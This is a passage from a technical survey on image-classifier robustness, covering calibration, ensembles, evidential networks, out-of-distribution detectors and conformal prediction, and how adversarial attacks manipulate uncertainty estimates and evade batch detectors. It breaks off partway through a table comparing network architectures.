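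Tramèr and colleagues tested whether small changes to MNIST digits could make people read them as different digits. For each digit, they searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and altered the original towards it within an ℓ∞ budget. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. With a budget of 0.4, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatically altered images and 88% of the handmade ones.

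A network with a proven robust accuracy of 87% at the same budget classified these images. On the 100 automatically altered images, its predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time but the labels people gave only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, its predictions matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes the original label is still correct even after a 3 has been changed into a 5.

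Robustness made this problem worse. After people relabelled automatically altered images, an ordinary network gave the same new label for 51% of them, while one of the networks with high ℓ∞ robustness did so for 8%. Adding rotations and shifts to adversarial training helped somewhat, but networks trained with large budgets still did worse than an ordinary one. These percentages are for a budget of 0.4, about 13 times the usual 8/255, so they do not apply to ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. The horses that came to look like dogs in Bartoldson and colleagues' tests suggest a milder form of the problem at 8/255.

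Robust networks can also classify images differently from people when the images lie outside any norm budget. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used four robust ImageNet networks trained at 4/255 in ℓ∞. A search program adjusted the input to BigGAN, an image generator, until one network assigned a high probability to class A and another assigned a high probability to class B. The program made 1,008 such images, and 60 people chose between the two classes, with ten people judging each image.

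The four networks agreed with individual people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time (chance is 50%) on images made to attack them. The majority choice of the other people matched each person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the images were still recognizable to people. The networks stayed near chance even when all ten people agreed.

Part of this result follows from the design. The two networks compared on each image give different answers, and every human answer agrees with exactly one of them, so average agreement across the four networks has to be about 50%. One network could still have matched people well while the others did poorly. In a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, a network that shared people's category boundaries reached more than 85% agreement. The experiment therefore shows that none of the four networks reliably agreed with people when compared with the others.

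Networks not used to make the images give a better idea of the general gap. Seventeen other robust networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among these networks, Reznik and colleagues found no significant relation between robust accuracy and agreement with people. They do not consider the disagreement a failure of the networks' ℓ∞ robustness. Adversarial training constrains predictions near natural photographs, and most of the generated images probably lie far from any of them.

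## How uncertainty estimates are computed and how they hold up under shift

Uncertainty estimates can help a system catch wrong predictions, but they don't make the predictions more robust. If a network mistakes a blurred truck for a cat with a confidence of 0.4 rather than 0.99, the answer is still wrong, but the surrounding system can abstain or raise an alarm. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gives the example of a post office that sorts letters by postcode and hands the doubtful ones to a person. This only works if confidence tends to be low when the prediction is wrong, including on inputs unlike the training data.

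### Softmax confidence and temperature scaling

The simplest estimate is the largest softmax probability. To measure how well calibrated it is, researchers sort n test predictions into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · | accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m |

Suppose half the predictions have an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 85%, and the other half have an average confidence of 65% and an accuracy of 60%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 5 percentage points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 percentage points.

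A classifier can have a low ECE even if its confidence is uninformative. One that answers "cat" to every CIFAR-10 image with a confidence of 0.1 has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. Many studies therefore also report the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, which penalizes uninformative predictions as well as miscalibrated ones.

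*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that larger networks were more accurate but worse calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a five-layer network from the 1990s had an expected calibration error of 4.85%, compared with 16.53% for a 110-layer ResNet. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by becoming more confident.

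Temperature scaling corrects this after training. The developer divides all logits by a constant T before the softmax,

p = softmax(z / T)

and picks the T that gives the lowest average loss on held-out labelled images. With T = 2, the logits 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does too. This one constant lowered the ResNet's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. But T is the same for every image, and the developer chose it on familiar ones.

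### Dropout, ensembles and disagreement

Gal and Ghahramani point out that softmax can return a probability close to 1 far from any training data, because the network is extrapolating. Several networks that fit the training data equally well may extrapolate differently, so disagreement between them can reveal that this confidence is unwarranted.

Dropout reduces overfitting by setting randomly chosen units of the network to zero on each training pass. Developers normally switch it off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, run the same image through the network many times and average the class probabilities. The method works with any network already trained with dropout.

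A deep ensemble averages the probabilities predicted by separately trained networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend using five networks of the same design, each trained on all the data from a different random starting point. Training each network on a random resample instead, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, made results worse.

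Both methods produce M lists of class probabilities, p₁ to p_M, with an average p̄. Entropy measures how spread out a list is:

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy of the average splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I

The first part is the expected entropy, the average doubt within each member's output. The remainder, I, is the mutual information, which measures disagreement between members. For two members and two classes:

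| Member 1 | Member 2 | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

The first two ensembles both give an average of (0.5, 0.5), so only the split between expected entropy and mutual information distinguishes them. Researchers usually read expected entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, from ambiguity in the data, and mutual information as epistemic uncertainty, from the model's lack of knowledge. More training data might settle the disagreement in the first ensemble but not the ambiguity in the second. The third ensemble looks certain whether its answer is right or wrong. Networks with the same design and training data can share a mistake, and the split does not reveal such mistakes.

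Researchers disagree about how to interpret the spread of predictions from dropout. Gal and Ghahramani derive it as an approximation to Bayesian inference, in which uncertainty about the parameters should shrink as data accumulates. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues object that any sensible approximation has to depend on the training data, whereas developers often fix the dropout rate before training. They find it more plausible that dropout acts as an ensemble whose members share parameters. Under either interpretation, experiments are needed to establish whether the spread is useful.

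### Evidential networks

Dropout and ensembles need several passes to show disagreement. An evidential network, as described in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018), needs only one. In place of softmax probabilities, it outputs a non-negative number eₖ for each of K classes, which its designers interpret as evidence. The class probabilities and an overall uncertainty u follow:

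S = K + Σₖ eₖ

pₖ = (eₖ + 1) / S

u = K / S

The values eₖ + 1 define a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible lists of class probabilities, which narrows as the evidence increases. *Deep, spatially coherent Inverse Sensor Models with Uncertainty Incorporation* (2019) describes these formulas as giving each class a belief of eₖ/S and dividing u equally among the classes.

With two classes and no evidence, the probabilities are (0.5, 0.5) and the uncertainty u is 1. With 50 units of evidence for each class, the probabilities are the same but u is about 0.02. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) interprets conflicting evidence as aleatoric uncertainty and missing evidence as epistemic. Training adds a penalty, weighted by λ, for moving away from the uniform Dirichlet distribution, to encourage low evidence where the data offers none.

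### Feature-distance detectors

A detector doesn't estimate the probability that a prediction is right. It computes a score s(x) for how unusual the input looks and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold τ. A nearest-neighbour detector works as follows:

1. Run the training images through the finished network and store the activity f̂ of a late layer for each.
2. For a new image, compute the distance from its f̂ to the k-th nearest stored one. This distance is the score.
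3. Compare it with τ, which the developer has set so that, for example, 95% of held-out familiar images pass.

Other detectors keep the threshold and change the score. One uses low softmax confidence. Another uses the energy, −log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ), which retains information that softmax discards. For example, the logits (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) give identical softmax probabilities but energies of −2.4 and −12.4. Others modify the network's internal activations before computing the score. According to *BootOOD* (2025), such methods are popular because they are simple and typically need no extra training.

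### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of classes and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, describes the split version, which uses labelled calibration examples kept out of training. Take 99 of them and a target error α of 10%:

1. Score each example by how badly the network's output fits the correct label, for instance 1 minus the probability of the correct class.
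2. Sort the scores and take number ⌈(99 + 1) × 0.9⌉, the 90th smallest, as the threshold q.
3. For a new image, return every class whose score is at most q.

If q is 0.8, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.2. If the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the set contains the first two classes.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 99 calibration examples and the new one is equally likely. The new example's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the threshold. The guarantee holds even if the network is poor, but the prediction sets are then larger. However, the 90% is an average over possible calibration sets, and with 99 examples the coverage from a particular calibration set typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.

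Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee is also an average over inputs. A system that covers 95% of images from a main hospital and 45% from a small clinic still reaches 90% if the clinic supplies a tenth of the images. Calibrating separately for each group fixes this, but it makes the prediction sets larger on average and leaves fewer calibration examples per group, as Cresswell notes. Guaranteeing 90% coverage for each individual input is impossible for arbitrary continuous distributions, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021).

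A system that answers automatically whenever the prediction set contains a single class may be less than 90% accurate on those answers. For example, if 40 of 100 images get single-class sets and all ten sets that omit the true class are among them, only 30 of the 40 automatic answers (75%) are correct.

### Calibration under corruption

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, made the first large comparison of these estimates under shift. They applied 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images and measured ECE on each corrupted set.

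| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Every method became less reliable as the corruption grew stronger. Temperature scaling still improved on plain softmax here, but on online advertising data with scrambled features it raised the median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3%. Ensembles held up best on images. Doubling the width of a single network did not give the same benefit, so the ensemble's advantage does not come from size alone. The ensemble needed ten times as much computation and storage as a single network, although five members gave most of the improvement. Dropout multiplies the computation but not the storage.

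On ImageNet, dropout had a lower ECE than plain softmax, so its confidence matched its accuracy better, but its probabilities were worse overall. Its median Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.754, compared with 0.733 for softmax and 0.667 for the ensemble.

The methods had even more trouble with classes that were not in their training data. Most methods trained on handwritten digits gave confident predictions on an entirely different set of images. In a genetics task that mixed ten known classes of bacteria with 60 unknown ones, even the best method was right on fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with a confidence of at least 0.9.

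### Calibration under natural shift

Artificial corruptions are a poor guide to natural changes, so Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 networks on eight tasks with realistic shifts, including new mammography scanners, different tissue stains and wildlife cameras in new places (*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, 2025).

For single networks, the most reliable correction was temperature scaling with photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, added to the calibration images, about one for every ten. It did at least as well under shift as a newer method designed for the purpose. The texture images presumably raise the temperature T, which lowers confidence on all images. That would also explain why calibration on familiar images got worse on several tasks.

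Changes to training helped when developers applied no correction afterwards. Combining label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full certainty, with a reward for higher entropy gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and halved the ECE of ordinary training on two of them. When developers did apply a correction after training, no special loss consistently beat the ordinary one.

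Ensembles of three networks were better calibrated under shift than their members. Setting a temperature for each member before averaging worked better on shifted data than setting one for the finished ensemble. Texture images were very useful for single networks but often made ensembles worse, perhaps because averaging had already lowered confidence enough. The best results came from ensembles of networks fine-tuned from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data.

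Pretrained models can still be poorly calibrated under shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested foundation models for satellite images and found an expected calibration error of 0.400 for one of them under heavy cloud. Temperature scaling, fitted on clear images, left it at 0.403. Ensembles helped only partly. Replacing the last stage with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that tracks distance from its training examples, helped more than the other methods. It roughly halved the overconfidence in heavy cloud at similar accuracy, but substantial overconfidence remained.

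*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (October 2026) reports that its new training method had a lower ECE than most of its competitors at every corruption level on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. Such results call for caution, because Roschewitz and colleagues found that several methods built for robustness to shift had no consistent advantage over simpler ones on the natural shifts they tested.

Shift breaks the conformal guarantee because blurred test images are not exchangeable with clean calibration images. In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), the split method failed under every ImageNet-C shift tested. Versions that allow for a stated amount of shift kept higher coverage but also degraded as the corruption grew. The developer has to choose this allowance in advance, much like the budget ε in adversarial training, and a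 larger allowance makes the prediction sets less informative. No version can cover an image from an unknown class, because the sets contain only known classes.

### What evidential and detection scores measure

The word "evidence" suggests that an evidential network counts relevant training examples. It doesn't. Each eₖ is an output of the network, and the training loss determines its size. Consider an input for which two classes really are equally likely, and the main part of the loss as *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) gives it, without the penalty:

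| Evidence for each class | Probabilities | u | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1.00 |
| 9 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.1 | 0.72 |
| 99 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.01 | 0.70 |

The loss keeps falling towards a limit of 0.69 as the evidence grows, whether the network was trained on ten such inputs or ten million. Only the penalty limits the evidence, so u depends on λ as well as on the data, which makes it hard to defend as a measure of the network's epistemic uncertainty.

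Even if u is not an exact quantity, a system can use it to decide when to abstain, as long as it is usually higher for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. Computing it takes only a single pass. Used this way, u is another detection score, and developers have to test it on the kinds of input they expect, because the loss on familiar data is little guide to the output far from that data.

Detection scores have a similar problem. They measure how unusual an input is for a particular network, but users want to know whether the network's answer is wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (2025) includes both new classes and drifted examples of known classes among the inputs a detector should find. A new class always leads to an error, but a snowy traffic sign may be unusual and still get the right label, in which case flagging it gains nothing. An unknown bird that resembles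 a known one may not be flagged. *BootOOD* reports that detectors often stop improving when the unfamiliar classes are close in meaning to the known ones.

Results also vary greatly with the test. *Catalyst* (2026) lists results for SCALE, a detector that rescales a network's internal activity, on a network trained on CIFAR-100. The figures appear to be the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. This share was 3.23% for LSUN-c and 78.54% for Places365, though both are collections of scene photographs, and averaged 38.31% over six collections. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attribute the inconsistency of leading methods to differences in how internal activity is distributed from one network to another. Higher accuracy does not ensure better detection either. *One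 Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) cites earlier large-scale tests in which the two were negatively correlated.

Choosing test images that are unfamiliar to a model has also become difficult. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) compared 40 methods but left out detectors built on foundation models, because those models' pretraining data probably included the test images or similar ones. The difficulties extend to tables of medical data, in which uncertainty estimates do not reliably detect unfamiliar patients, according to *Trust Issues* (2020).

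Researchers who develop detectors think much of this can be fixed. Guglielmo and Masana replace the sorted activity values with a fixed profile taken from familiar data, and report strong results across datasets and network designs without any tuning. This could well reduce the variation between networks, but it cannot recover a difference between two images once the network's features have discarded it.

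### The cost of abstaining

The table uses the SCALE figures to estimate the effect of abstaining on images that the detector rejects. It gives the system's coverage, which is the share of all images it answers, and the share of those answers that are wrong. The estimates assume that 95% of familiar images pass the detector, that the classifier gets 5% of those wrong, and that all unfamiliar images belong to unknown classes, so every answer to one is an error.

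| Unfamiliar share of inputs | Detector passes 3.23% of them | Detector passes 38.31% | Detector passes 78.54% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% answered, 5% wrong | 95% answered, 5% wrong | 95% answered, 5% wrong |
| 10% | 86% answered, 5% wrong | 89% answered, 9% wrong | 93% answered, 13% wrong |
| 30% | 67% answered, 6% wrong | 78% answered, 19% wrong | 90% answered, 30% wrong |
| 50% | 49% answered, 8% wrong | 67% answered, 32% wrong | 87% answered, 48% wrong |

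With the best detection rate, errors stay low but people have to handle more images. Out of 1,000 images a day, they would receive 50 if all were familiar and 509 if half were unfamiliar. With the worst rate, they would receive only 132 from the same mix, and 416 of the 868 automatic answers would be wrong. A stricter threshold reduces errors but also rejects more familiar images. With an even mix, keeping the error rate to 10% means automatically answering no more than one unfamiliar image for every 18 familiar ones.

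If unfamiliar inputs make up only 1% of the total and the detector passes 38.31% of them, nearly nine in ten flagged images are familiar, and the classifier would have classified many of those correctly. Reviewers who mostly see false alarms may stop checking carefully. The error figures would be lower if some unfamiliar inputs were drifted examples of known classes, and higher if an attacker could manipulate the detector's score.

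## Attacks on uncertainty estimates

An attacker who can alter an image slightly can change a network's confidence as well as its answer. If a system abstains whenever the network isn't confident, an attacker can therefore also target the decision to abstain. Abstaining protects the system only if the attacker can't control when it happens.

### Objectives for the attacker

An ordinary attack raises the loss on the correct label y without targeting the model's confidence. An attacker may instead have one of three aims, each expressed as an optimization problem over the same set of allowed changes S(x). Here pₖ(x′) is the probability the model assigns to class k on the altered image x′.

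- *A confident wrong answer*, which the system accepts without review: max over x′ in S(x) and k ≠ y of pₖ(x′)
- *A correct answer with low confidence*, so that the system abstains: min over x′ in S(x) of p_y(x′), with y still the most probable class
- *An unfamiliar input that looks familiar*: min over x′ in S(x) of s(x′), where s is the detector's score, such as the entropy of the class probabilities

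An attacker can use PGD for all three goals by changing the loss it optimizes. Attacks that lower a model's confidence can do harm without causing any wrong answers. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller et al., 2024) gives the example of a hospital that orders more tests whenever a model is unsure about a patient. An attacker who raises the uncertainty for every patient can overload the hospital.

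According to Ledda and colleagues, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) were the first to attack uncertainty estimates, in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation without Harming Accuracy*. Their attack lowers the confidence of correct predictions and raises the confidence of wrong ones while keeping every predicted label the same, so accuracy does not change. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and the system answers only the 800 on which it is most confident. If all 100 errors are among the other 200 images, every answer is right. If the attack makes the errors the most confident predictions, 100 of the 800 answers are wrong, an error rate of 12.5%, compared with 10% without any abstention.

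This attacker has to know which predictions are wrong. Ledda and colleagues study one who doesn't, and who simply pushes the uncertainty of every input up or down. With ŷ as the class predicted on the original image and K as the number of classes, the attacker minimizes one of two losses:

lower uncertainty: −log p_ŷ(x′)

higher uncertainty: −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x′)

### Disagreement between ensemble members

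Ensembles seem to offer protection, because an alteration that fools one network may not fool the others, and their disagreement then reveals the attack. That works against an attacker who has access to only one member. An attacker who has all M members can aim at their average p̄ instead:

min over x′ in S(x) of −log p̄ₖ(x′), for a wrong class k

If the attack succeeds completely, every member gives class k a probability near 1. The total entropy then approaches zero, and so does the disagreement, because mutual information never exceeds total entropy. Each step needs a gradient from every member, so it takes M times as much computation as attacking one member.

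Linear classifiers show how much larger the alteration has to be. Take M of them, with weight vectors of length 1 and the same inner product ρ between every pair. Shifting all their scores by c in the harmful direction requires an ℓ2 change of length

c · √( M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ) )

An attacker needs a perturbation of length c against a single linear classifier, 2.24c against five with unrelated weights (ρ = 0), and 1.29c against five with ρ = 0.5. Neural networks aren't linear, but members trained on the same data are probably related too. An ensemble may therefore force the attacker to use a larger perturbation, but disagreement among its members is not independent evidence of an attack.

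### Bayesian models under attack

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its parameters and averages its predictions over random draws from that distribution. Some researchers have suggested that such networks inherently resist attacks. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) point out in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* that most tests of this idea attacked the average prediction but not the uncertainty estimates.

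Their own attack can target either. To raise uncertainty, it moves the average class probabilities μ(x′) towards a target G that gives every class the same probability. The gradient of the squared distance is

2 (μ(x′) − G)ᵀ ∇μ(x′)

The attacker estimates both factors from random draws of the parameters, using separate draws for each because shared draws would bias their product. A second version of the attack uses KL divergence to compare the whole predictive distribution with the target. Both versions need only samples from the model's predictions and their gradients, and Arce and colleagues could run the attack on a deep ensemble with minimal changes.

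They tested it on a small Bayesian network for MNIST digits, with two hidden layers of ten units each. The unfamiliar inputs were images of the letters A to J from notMNIST. Without an attack, digits had low entropy and letters had high entropy, so entropy was a useful detector of unfamiliar inputs. An attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 raised the digits' entropy so much that the detector became almost useless. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that budget changes each of the 784 pixels by about 0.018 when spread evenly. Lowering the letters' entropy was harder, but the same budget nearly removed the difference in entropy between letters and digits.

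Arce and colleagues also mixed equal numbers of digits and letters and kept only the images with the lowest entropy, as an abstaining system would. Accuracy on the kept images was high before the attack but fell sharply after it, whatever share they kept.

Uncertainty that comes from noise in the data can be hard to manipulate. In a simulated linear regression with 1,000 training points and two unrelated inputs, almost all the uncertainty came from noise, and the attack could not increase it. With only ten training points, the attack could raise uncertainty by moving inputs away from the training data. It also worked with 1,000 points when the two inputs had a correlation of about 0.98, because the data then contained little information about some combinations of inputs.

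The MNIST attacks assume full knowledge of the model, and the evidence on attackers who know less is mixed. When the task was to predict wine quality from 11 chemical measurements, an attacker with the training data but a different network design manipulated the predicted quality almost as well as one with full knowledge. Attacks on the whole predictive distribution also carried over well. In the simulated regression, however, no attack raised the uncertainty when the attacker used different data and different prior assumptions.

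### Entropy under attacks on the label

Attacks that don't target a model's uncertainty still change it. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) attacked CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with short text descriptions of the classes. They used PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and a version of AutoAttack on 16 datasets, with an ℓ∞ budget of only 1/255. Average accuracy fell from 64% to about 4% or less, depending on the attack. Entropy also fell on most datasets, so CLIP's predictions were usually more confident for the altered images than for the originals.

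By contrast, *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which attacked images lay near decision boundaries and had higher predictive uncertainty than clean ones. An attack can either raise or lower uncertainty because entropy first rises and then falls as the attack pushes an image across a boundary. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one starts with a probability of 0.9, so the entropy is 0.47 bits. At the boundary, the probability is 0.5 and the entropy is 1 bit. If the attack continues until the probability is 0.05, the entropy is only 0.29 bits, less than at the start. An attack that stops just past the boundary therefore leaves an uncertain prediction, while one that keeps raising the loss can produce a confident error.

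High uncertainty under an attack that targets only the label is weak evidence of safety, because the attacker had no reason to keep uncertainty low. Zhou and colleagues tested a detector based on the spread of a network's internal features over a batch of images, which is a different quantity from entropy. With ten images altered by ordinary PGD, the detector caught every batch, but it caught only 18.6% of batches when the attack was also designed to keep the spread normal. Carlini and Wagner reached a similar conclusion in 2017, when they bypassed ten published detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*.

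### Adversarial training as a defence

Ledda and colleagues argue that ordinary adversarial training also makes uncertainty harder to manipulate. With two classes, entropy is highest at the decision boundary, so an attack that cannot reach the boundary cannot produce maximum uncertainty. Their argument about false confidence depends on an idealized result. If z is the true probability of a class and an attacker can shift the network's output by β, the best output for an adversarially trained network is

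α = z − β(2z − 1)

For z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, α is 0.74. The network is less confident than it should be, so an attacker must raise its confidence by more to make it look certain. The proof covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an equilibrium.

They then attacked 23 robust networks from RobustBench with 150 steps of PGD, with full access to each network and the usual ℓ∞ budgets. For each image, they measured the uncertainty span, the difference between the highest and lowest entropy that the attack could produce. With ten classes, the largest possible span is ln 10, or about 2.30. The table shows the range using four of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks. Its last column gives how much accuracy exceeded confidence, on average, on clean images.

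| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Mean span | Underconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 85.71% | 52.48% | 0.335 | 39 points |
| Modified WideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 0.368 | 27 points |
| ResNet-50 | 87.03% | 49.25% | 0.821 | 9 points |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 93.69% | 63.89% | 0.920 | 15 points |

Robust accuracy does not predict the span reliably. The ResNet-18 has one of the smallest spans and one of the lowest robust accuracies. (One other network had an even smaller span, but Ledda and colleagues consider its result unreliable because its design obstructs gradients.)

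A small span can also be a side effect of low confidence. Excluding the unreliable result, the five networks with the smallest spans were all underconfident by at least 27 points, while the seven with the largest spans were underconfident by at most 19. Temperature scaling with a large T would also shrink a network's span without changing any of its answers. A better test is whether the system still distinguishes familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

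Ledda and colleagues ran this test on six of the networks, using images from CIFAR-100 classes that the networks had not learned. They report the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image has higher entropy than a random familiar one (0.5 is chance). When the attack lowered the entropy of the unfamiliar images, the AUROC of five networks fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68. A network with a span of 0.347 lost about as much AUROC as one with a span of 0.555. The AUROC of the sixth, the WideResNet-28-10 in the table, fell from 0.840 to 0.348, so the altered unfamiliar images usually had lower entropy than the familiar ones. An attacker who also raised the entropy of familiar images could lower the AUROC further. Adversarial training helps, because small changes can completely defeat undefended networks on this task, but detectors are still much weaker under attack than their clean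 results suggest.

For CLIP, Lu and colleagues add a term to adversarial fine-tuning that makes the model's evidence on an attacked image match its evidence on the clean one. They interpret CLIP's outputs as the parameters α of a Dirichlet distribution and penalize

KL( Dir(α on the attacked image) ‖ Dir(α on the clean image) )

This preserves the overall amount of evidence, which softmax probabilities discard. Over the 16 datasets, the term raised clean accuracy from 43.8% to 54.2% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 28.7% to 30.6%. Matching only the softmax probabilities raised clean accuracy by about one point and accuracy under attack by less than half a point. The fine-tuned model was also more uncertain about attacked images than about clean ones, as intended. The attackers in these tests had full access to the model but tried only to change its predicted label, so the results don't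 show how the model would respond to an attacker who tries to lower its entropy.

### Training the network to doubt altered images

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which Stutz, Hein and Schiele proposed in 2020, has a different purpose. Instead of teaching the network to classify attacked images correctly, it teaches the network to be unsure about them, so that a confidence threshold can reject them. For an altered image x′ at distance d = ‖x′ − x‖∞ from the original, the training target is

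λ · (the correct label) + (1 − λ) · (equal probabilities for all classes), where λ = (1 − min(1, d/ε))^ρ

The constant ρ sets how quickly the target becomes uniform. With ρ = 10 and ten classes, a perturbation of one tenth of the budget lowers the target for the correct class to about 0.41, and at the full budget every class has a target of 0.1. Training uses attacks that search for inputs the network misclassifies with high confidence.

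Ordinary adversarial training does not train the network on changes larger than ε. Stutz and colleagues hoped that their method would keep confidence low beyond that limit, and found that rejecting low-confidence inputs also worked for larger changes and other norms. They assumed an attacker who knows the defence and maximizes confidence in a wrong class. The method makes it easier for an attacker to force the system to abstain, because it trains the network to lose confidence when someone alters an image.

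### Conformal prediction under attack

Attacks break conformal prediction's guarantee for the same reason distribution shift does. If the prediction set contains every class to which the model assigns a probability of at least 0.2, an attacker can remove the correct class by pushing its probability below 0.2.

A robust version needs a limit on how far an attack can move the probabilities, and randomized smoothing provides one. Let p be the average probability of a class over copies of the image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. No change with an ℓ2 length of up to r can lower p below

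Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, a class with an average probability of 0.2 keeps at least 0.033 under attack. If calibration with these averages on clean images gives a cut-off of 0.2 for 90% coverage, lowering the cut-off to 0.033 preserves that coverage under every attack within the limit. The lower cut-off can also enlarge the prediction set. For average probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the set grows from two classes to three. In practice, the developer estimates the averages from a finite number of noisy copies, so has to allow for sampling error.

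The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the network, the calibration data and the cut-off. It requires that the attacker cannot alter the calibration data and stays within the ℓ2 limit. It does not limit the size of the sets, so an attacker can still add classes to them, and a system that acts only on single-class sets would then abstain.

### Detecting attacks in batches

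Zhou and colleagues look for attacks in groups of inputs because, as they note from earlier work, detecting a single attacked image is nearly as hard as classifying it correctly. Their detector, USAD, compares a batch of recent inputs with a reference set of clean images:

1. Compute the network's late-layer features for both sets and compare how widely they spread.
2. Add random noise to each image several times and compare how its features vary.
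3. Combine the two differences into one statistic, taking account of their correlation on clean data.
4. Shuffle the images between the two sets many times and recompute the statistic. Raise an alarm if the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones.

The shuffling keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5% per batch, as long as clean inputs come from the same distribution as the reference set. A service that checks 200 batches a day could still have about ten false alarms. A harmless change in the inputs can also trigger an alarm if it affects the same features.

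In the adaptive test, the attacker knows the network and the statistic, and tries to cause errors while keeping the statistic low. The table shows the share of fully attacked CIFAR-10 batches that each test detected at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

| Test | 10 images, PGD | 10 images, adaptive | 50 images, PGD | 50 images, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature spread | 100% | 18.6% | 100% | 61.4% |
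| Response to noise | 48.6% | 38.8% | 100% | 91.4% |
| USAD (both) | 100% | 81.8% | 100% | 100% |

The combination holds up much better than the spread alone, probably because the attacker has to satisfy two constraints while still causing errors. But an attacker can alter fewer images. When ten of 50 images were attacked with ordinary PGD, USAD detected 35% of the batches and the spread test alone detected 77.8%. The spread test is therefore better against attackers who don't know about it and alter only some images, while USAD is better against attackers who know about the spread test and alter every image. An attacker who knew about the test and altered only some images would probably be harder to detect than either result suggests.

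## How results depend on the network architecture

Researchers claim that some architectures, or arrangements of a network's layers, become more robust than others when each is trained well. They also claim that a training recipe tuned for one architecture can work badly on another. These claims are easy to confuse because a poor recipe makes a good architecture look weak.

Most research on adversarial training has used convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image to detect the same local patterns everywhere. A ResNet is a convolutional network whose blocks add their input to their output, and ConvNeXt is a modernized ResNet. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and uses attention to combine information from all the patches. Swin is a transformer that limits attention to small windows and, like ConvNeXt, reduces the resolution in stages.

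### Four networks on the same images

*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) tested adversarially trained ImageNet networks on the same 1,000 images, using AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 4/255. The table shows the four networks that Reznik and colleagues later compared with human observers.

| Network | Type | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
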